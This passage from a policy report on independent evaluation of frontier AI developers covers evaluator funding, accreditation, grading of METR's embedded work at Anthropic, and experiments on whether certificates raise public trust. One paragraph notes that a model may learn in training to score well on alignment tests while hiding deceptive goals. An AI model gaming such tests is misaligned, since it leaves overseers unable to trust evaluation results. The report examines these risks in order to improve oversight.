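4. After a set period, the fund moves that evaluator to another company.
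5. Evaluators can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The contribution resembles a levy because it grows with a company's spending, but it would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its evaluator could leave the fund. A levy required by law would prevent that, though the evaluator would still need a right of access. The arrangement would pay evaluators centrally and appoint them neutrally, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, but it would also need something like the repeat measurements that kept those auditors honest.

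Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would give the companies influence over it from the beginning. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards and that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator. The second condition would be hard for a common fund to meet, because evaluators would depend on the fund instead of on a developer. Donations or a second fund would reduce that dependence.

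Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's agreement with Accenture still relies on direct payment.

### Who checks the evaluators

Customers also need to know whether an evaluator is any good. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies call one of a handful of well-known evaluators. Brown would begin with accreditation, in which an outside body checks that an evaluator is competent and follows the rules.

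Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, the government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

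An accreditor can check an evaluator's finances and computer security now, but judging its methods is harder. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she has to help every client define what a good result is. When evaluators use different criteria, an accreditor has little basis for deciding which of two conflicting results is right.

If a system passes an evaluation and later hurts someone, it is often unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the customer is legally liable. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices.

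Licensed private regulators would have more power than accredited auditors. In this design, the government sets a goal, such as a limit on the risk of catastrophe, and licenses private organisations to write detailed rules for meeting it and check whether developers follow them. Each developer must choose a licensed regulator, and the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails. The FRONTIER Act would adopt part of this idea by licensing competing auditors.

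The design is meant for governments that lack the staff to write technical rules or revise them every few months. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, a government would have to be able to tell lenient regulators from strict ones, which takes much of the expertise it lacks.

### Grading METR's arrangement at Anthropic

METR's work inside Anthropic shows how these rules apply in practice. Since October 2026, its six researchers have seen most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, but not the models' architecture.

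The arrangement reaches AL3 for time, because the researchers have already had more than 20 business days. It probably also reaches AL3 for information about Anthropic's tests, since the researchers can look for internal reports themselves. It probably falls short on access to the model, because AL3 includes the model's internal states, which can reveal a good deal about its architecture, and Anthropic withholds the architecture. The overall grade is therefore most likely AL2, provided that METR can fine-tune models and see the probabilities behind their answers. Extra time does not raise the grade, because it cannot replace access to the model's internal states.

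The assurance level depends on what METR does with its access. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. The new arrangement gives METR enough time and access for AAL-2, but to reach that level METR would have to repeat some of Anthropic's tests, check that the models it examined are the ones in use, and base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself.

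METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research came close in some respects, but it addressed one question, relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, and was separate from the embedded team's work. The fair grade for now is AAL-1. AAL-2 is achievable, but AAL-3 is not, because it requires authority to examine anything and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports.

| Rule on independence | METR at Anthropic | Grade |
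|---|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on findings | METR takes no fee | Met |
| Lead auditors own no shares | Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold none | Met, if METR's staff comply |
| No heavy dependence on one client | No company money, but free tokens and access that METR cannot buy elsewhere | Met for money only |
| A wait before changing sides | Not among Anthropic's stated conditions for evaluators | Not shown |
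| A neutral body chooses the evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | Not met |

AAL-2 also calls for an accredited auditor. METR is not accredited, but it cannot be blamed for that because such accreditation hardly exists yet. A more serious problem is that Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. METR is more financially independent than Accenture, but neither has a right to continue in its role.

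### Too few people, and too many secrets

The most practical objection to all these rules is that there aren't enough qualified people to apply them. The Frontier Model Forum made this point in 2025, and it is still fair. According to Fathom, few people have both a professional auditor's understanding of independence and evidence and an AI researcher's understanding of how the systems fail.

Brundage and colleagues propose putting a lead auditor in charge of specialists from several organisations, or having large professional firms work with small AI testing groups. Accenture's purchase of expertise through Faculty resembles the second arrangement and shows how a large firm can introduce conflicts of interest. Developers also need staff to answer evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

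Because evaluators are scarce, it makes sense to concentrate on the most capable models and begin with AAL-2. The shortage does little to justify letting developers choose their evaluators, since a neutral fund would draw on the same people.

Developers also worry about security. An evaluator given a model without safeguards could misuse it, and one that finds a way past a filter could leak it. The probabilities behind a model's answers can also help someone work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use temporary accounts, with a record of every file they open. Other industries already let auditors read sensitive papers in supervised rooms.

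These measures protect information in files better than information that evaluators remember. An evaluator who spends months at Anthropic and then moves to OpenAI may unintentionally pass on a useful trick. Using a separate team for each developer would reduce this risk but worsen the shortage of people. Rotating evaluators between companies, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would protect independence but make such leaks more likely.

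### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Cotra doubts that the field is ready to audit the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Even a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

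She therefore wants outsiders to produce evidence before they verify anything. They would work like scientists, turning a worry into a hypothesis, finding several ways to test it, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then try one another's safety methods, and independent scientists could help decide the standards. A catastrophe would hurt those scientists like everyone else, but they would gain much less from faster development than a developer's employees would, so they would probably accept less risk.

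Her proposal favours the kind of work her employer, METR, already does, but her argument about hidden goals and deception is still strong. If auditors made today's alignment tests a standard, developers would have even more reason to train models to pass them.

The argument is weaker for questions about a company's conduct. Even without a mature science of alignment, an auditor can find out whether a company followed its release procedure or kept an outdated filter in use. OpenAI's failure in May to pass on a warning about its agents was a problem of conduct, and an audit of its incident reporting might have caught it.

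Brundage and colleagues also argue that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret and outsiders may need an expert to interpret such details. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

The two proposals are compatible if auditors limit themselves to what they can check. Auditors could start examining companies' conduct and security now, while investigators publish evidence about whether models have dangerous goals. Passing the first audits would show that a developer follows its own rules, but it would not prove that its models are safe.

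## Does outside involvement raise trust?

Most Americans want outsiders to test AI systems, and surveys cover this question fairly well. The evidence on whether people believe the results of such tests comes mostly from experiments with certificates for ordinary AI products, such as software that sorts job applications. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether outside review makes people believe a frontier developer's safety claims.

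### Whom people want as testers

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, asked a nationally representative sample of American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures total 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one. Many of them probably wanted outsiders to check a company's tests rather than replace them.

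People were stricter about who should write the rules. Only 16% would let each company write its own, while 53% would accept rules that companies agreed on together and 54% wanted the government to write them.

Two campaigning organisations have published similar results. In Fathom's *Insights Report* (2025), 56% of Americans said they trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. Fathom promotes licensed independent regulators, so this result supports its case. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 69% would most trust sources such as academic and nonprofit AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Gallup has less of a stake in the answer, and independent experts came first in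 its survey too.

Support for outside checks was even broader in 2026. In June, 89% of the 1,690 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported compulsory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The question included no drawback, which makes it easy to say yes. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% still favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

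This demand probably owes a lot to distrust of the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also see growing suspicion of "safety-washing", in which a company talks about safety to improve its image. Americans also doubt their government. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure appropriate use. Yet people can want a government to have a power that they doubt it will use well, and 80% in the Verasight survey wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

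None of these results shows that the outside checks of the past two years have made anyone trust the companies more. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, but few people could have heard of an AI evaluator by then. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies instead, so its much worse figure can't show that trust has since fallen. Its poll also came out soon after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, which could have pushed opinion in opposite directions.

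The surveys also ask about an idealized "independent expert", without mentioning an employer, funder or former colleagues. A respondent who pictures a university professor might feel differently about Accenture, which helps sell the models it evaluates. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Opinions about particular evaluators are probably even less informed.

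### Experiments with certificates

A certificate is a simple way to tell the public that an outsider has checked something. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 302 Swiss adults, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated how much they would trust the AI in each. Participants were then shown the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate, and rated their trust again, assuming the AI had earned it.

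Trust rose in both cases, by 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations across the study's measures. The researchers call these effects small to medium. But the same people rated their trust before and after an explanation of the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study also had no comparison group to show how ratings change when people answer twice without the explanation.

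*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a preregistered online experiment. Seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, though trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. This may mean that seals raise trust when people trust the issuer, or only that some people are more trusting than others. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

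The newest experiments found larger effects. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to see a fictional AI system with or without a certificate. In the first two experiments, the system, MyJob, decided which job applicants to invite for an interview. The third also used systems that assessed university applications or recommended music and television series. The table shows the change in trust in the system's competence for these experiments and in general trust for the Swiss study.

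| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 Swiss adults | Before and after the label | 9.1 points out of 100 |
| The same study, low stakes | The same people | Before and after the label | 6.6 points out of 100 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 people, mostly in Germany | Simple label or none | 0.95 on a 7-point scale |
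| Second | 232 people, mostly in Germany | Simple or detailed label, or none | 2.06 (simple) and 2.63 (detailed) |
| Third | 846 people, nearly all in Britain | Detailed label or a notice that there was none | About 0.8 |

The first two experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages, and the same simple label had more than twice the effect in the second as in the first. The third is the most reliable because its sample was large and designed to represent the British population. Its figure may still be too high for everyday use, because participants who saw no label were told that the system "has not received a certification label", whereas most products without a label don't mention that they lack one.

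In the third experiment, participants who saw a certified system and then an uncertified one trusted the uncertified system less than people who had seen no certificate. If the same is true of frontier AI, a developer that refuses outside evaluation could lose trust when its rivals accept it. That pressure would be useful, but it might also lead developers to look for the easiest certificate to get.

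Researchers have tried to explain the mixed results with a "trust tipping point", but they define it differently. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a 2025 study of automated investment advice, describes a threshold of perceived trustworthiness below which labels help a system and above which they add nothing. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) says that labels help most when trust is moderate and least when it is very low or very high. The difference matters for frontier developers because three-quarters of Americans distrust the companies' leaders. If the first account is right, outside checks could help these developers a great deal, but if the second is right, many people may already be too suspicious for a certificate to change their minds.

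All these results concern what people say they would trust or use before trying it. In one experiment, though, 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the study, reports that people initially trusted a certified system more (an average of 3.53, versus 3.19 for an uncertified one) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used the system, its reliability mattered most. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

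The certificate did help in one way. Among people with an unreliable system, those who had seen a certificate followed the system's correct advice more often. The certificate may have stopped some of them from dismissing all its advice.

Few experiments check whether people trust the right systems. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) recommends comparing a signal's effect on good and bad examples, a method from research on websites. By that standard, a useful certificate would raise trust in a safe system but not in a dangerous one. The Swiss study and *Beyond Black Boxes* didn't vary how good the systems were, so they can't show that the extra trust was warranted.

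### More trust without less risk

People trusted MyJob, a system invented by researchers, more when they were shown a logo and a short paragraph about an unnamed foundation, even though no auditor had examined it. A company could presumably get much the same effect from a certificate based on very little auditing.

A narrow check can also raise trust in things it never covered. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and "reliability" includes keeping the service running. Some of the 12 people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues noticed that the label didn't show how often the AI was right, and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Survey participants still gave labelled systems higher ratings for uses such as medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters most, though only 55% agreed that the label addressed their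 concerns.

Frontier developers can get a similar benefit from a respected evaluator's name. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work on GPT-6 Astra to fit the time it had and, to its credit, disclosed this. But a customer who reads only that SecureBio tested the model can't tell whether the test was hurried or thorough, and system cards often give few details of how evaluators reached their results.

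A company can also adopt accountability procedures without changing what it does. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that competition may tempt AI companies to overstate their commitment to responsible practices, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. An audit can be valuable to a company even if the public never hears of it. Brundage and colleagues note that a favourable audit could help in a lawsuit by suggesting that someone else, such as the user, was to blame.

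In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of British public life. He argued that auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, so an audit could reassure people without showing whether the work was any good. Organisations also learned to make themselves easy to audit. When an audit failed, people usually asked for more auditing and seldom questioned what audits could achieve.

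An AI developer could likewise write down a procedure for approving releases, keep perfect records of every meeting, and pass an audit of the procedure while its executives approved every model put before them. Investigators could consult the records after an accident, but keeping them wouldn't make an accident less likely.

A respected outside reviewer can keep its doubts private, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. In February 2001 its senior partners discussed Enron's aggressive accounting, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept the client. Investors didn't hear about the partners' doubts. An audit opinion was then a short standard text that either approved the accounts or didn't, with no room for such doubts.

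Audit reform after Enron gives more reason for hope. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits and losses once inspections began, suggesting that investors trusted the accounts more.

Trust in outside inspection seems to have some basis. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, with those in countries that did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls.

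This is probably the best evidence that trust and reliability can rise together. But investors have money at stake and watch unusually closely, and false accounts often come to light within a few years. An AI developer could have weak protection against a rare catastrophe for a decade without anyone finding out. The reform also subjected auditors to inspectors who could punish them. AI evaluators face nothing comparable, so adding evaluators won't necessarily have the same effect.

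### When an evaluator publishes a fault

A critical finding might lower trust in a developer at first but make its later claims more believable. Martin Eisend's meta-analysis *Two-sided advertising* (2006) offers some support for this, finding that advertisers seem more credible when they admit a drawback of their product. But advertisers choose what to admit, usually something minor, whereas Anthropic didn't choose what METR criticized.

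Research on trust in psychology is less encouraging. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, told people that many findings in psychology had failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Trust in the field fell, and telling people about greater openness and other improvements didn't restore it. A developer that publishes a critical review and then fixes the problem may therefore wait a long time for trust to improve. The comparison isn't exact, since psychologists were admitting faults in a whole field and METR was criticizing one argument.

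People's reactions to redactions are harder to predict. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. But the question didn't mention that some details could help an attacker, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a redaction made for a good reason.

Incomplete information can still be useful. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between AI systems in a simulated market without knowing which ones were poor. This discouraged them from using AI, and partial disclosure could improve their decisions. But the participants were choosing a product, and the missing information was about its quality. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research have no such choice to make and can't find out later whether they judged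 correctly.

Nobody appears to have tested how people react to faults or redactions in a frontier developer's safety report, though it wouldn't be hard. Researchers could give one group a developer's summary alone and give other groups the same summary with an evaluator's approval, serious criticism, or approval with disclosed redactions. They could then show every group a second claim from the same developer and ask who believed it. To learn whether the trust was warranted, they would also have to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether people noticed.

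### Different audiences

Even within the public, trust in AI varies. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 46% of people who used AI trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Many of the outside tests check whether a chatbot could help build a weapon, but a user may care more about whether it gives correct answers.

Researchers pay more attention to the terms of an evaluation. The open letter on embedded evaluators suggests that many of them were worried by an arrangement that may reassure Accenture's clients. The letter is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because its signatories selected themselves. Experts may also want different tests. In another study that OwnYourAI summarises, they wanted the certification of medical AI to assess how well doctors and the system work together, not only how well the system performs alone.

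Researchers don't seem to have asked officials in a rival state, through a survey or experiment, what would convince them, and a poll of Americans is a poor guide to that. A Chinese official would probably want Chinese inspectors to take part, or technical evidence such as the hardware checks proposed for AAL-4.

A developer's own staff may know about faults that an evaluator missed, in which case an approving report would make them trust the evaluator less. Staff who fear for their jobs, as some at OpenAI reportedly do, are unlikely to correct the report.

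No one appears to have published a survey of staff on this either. A trusted outsider could run an anonymous one after each evaluation, asking whether the report left out a serious problem that the respondent knew about. Employees who own shares might be reluctant to say yes, but even a few detailed answers would give the evaluator something to investigate.
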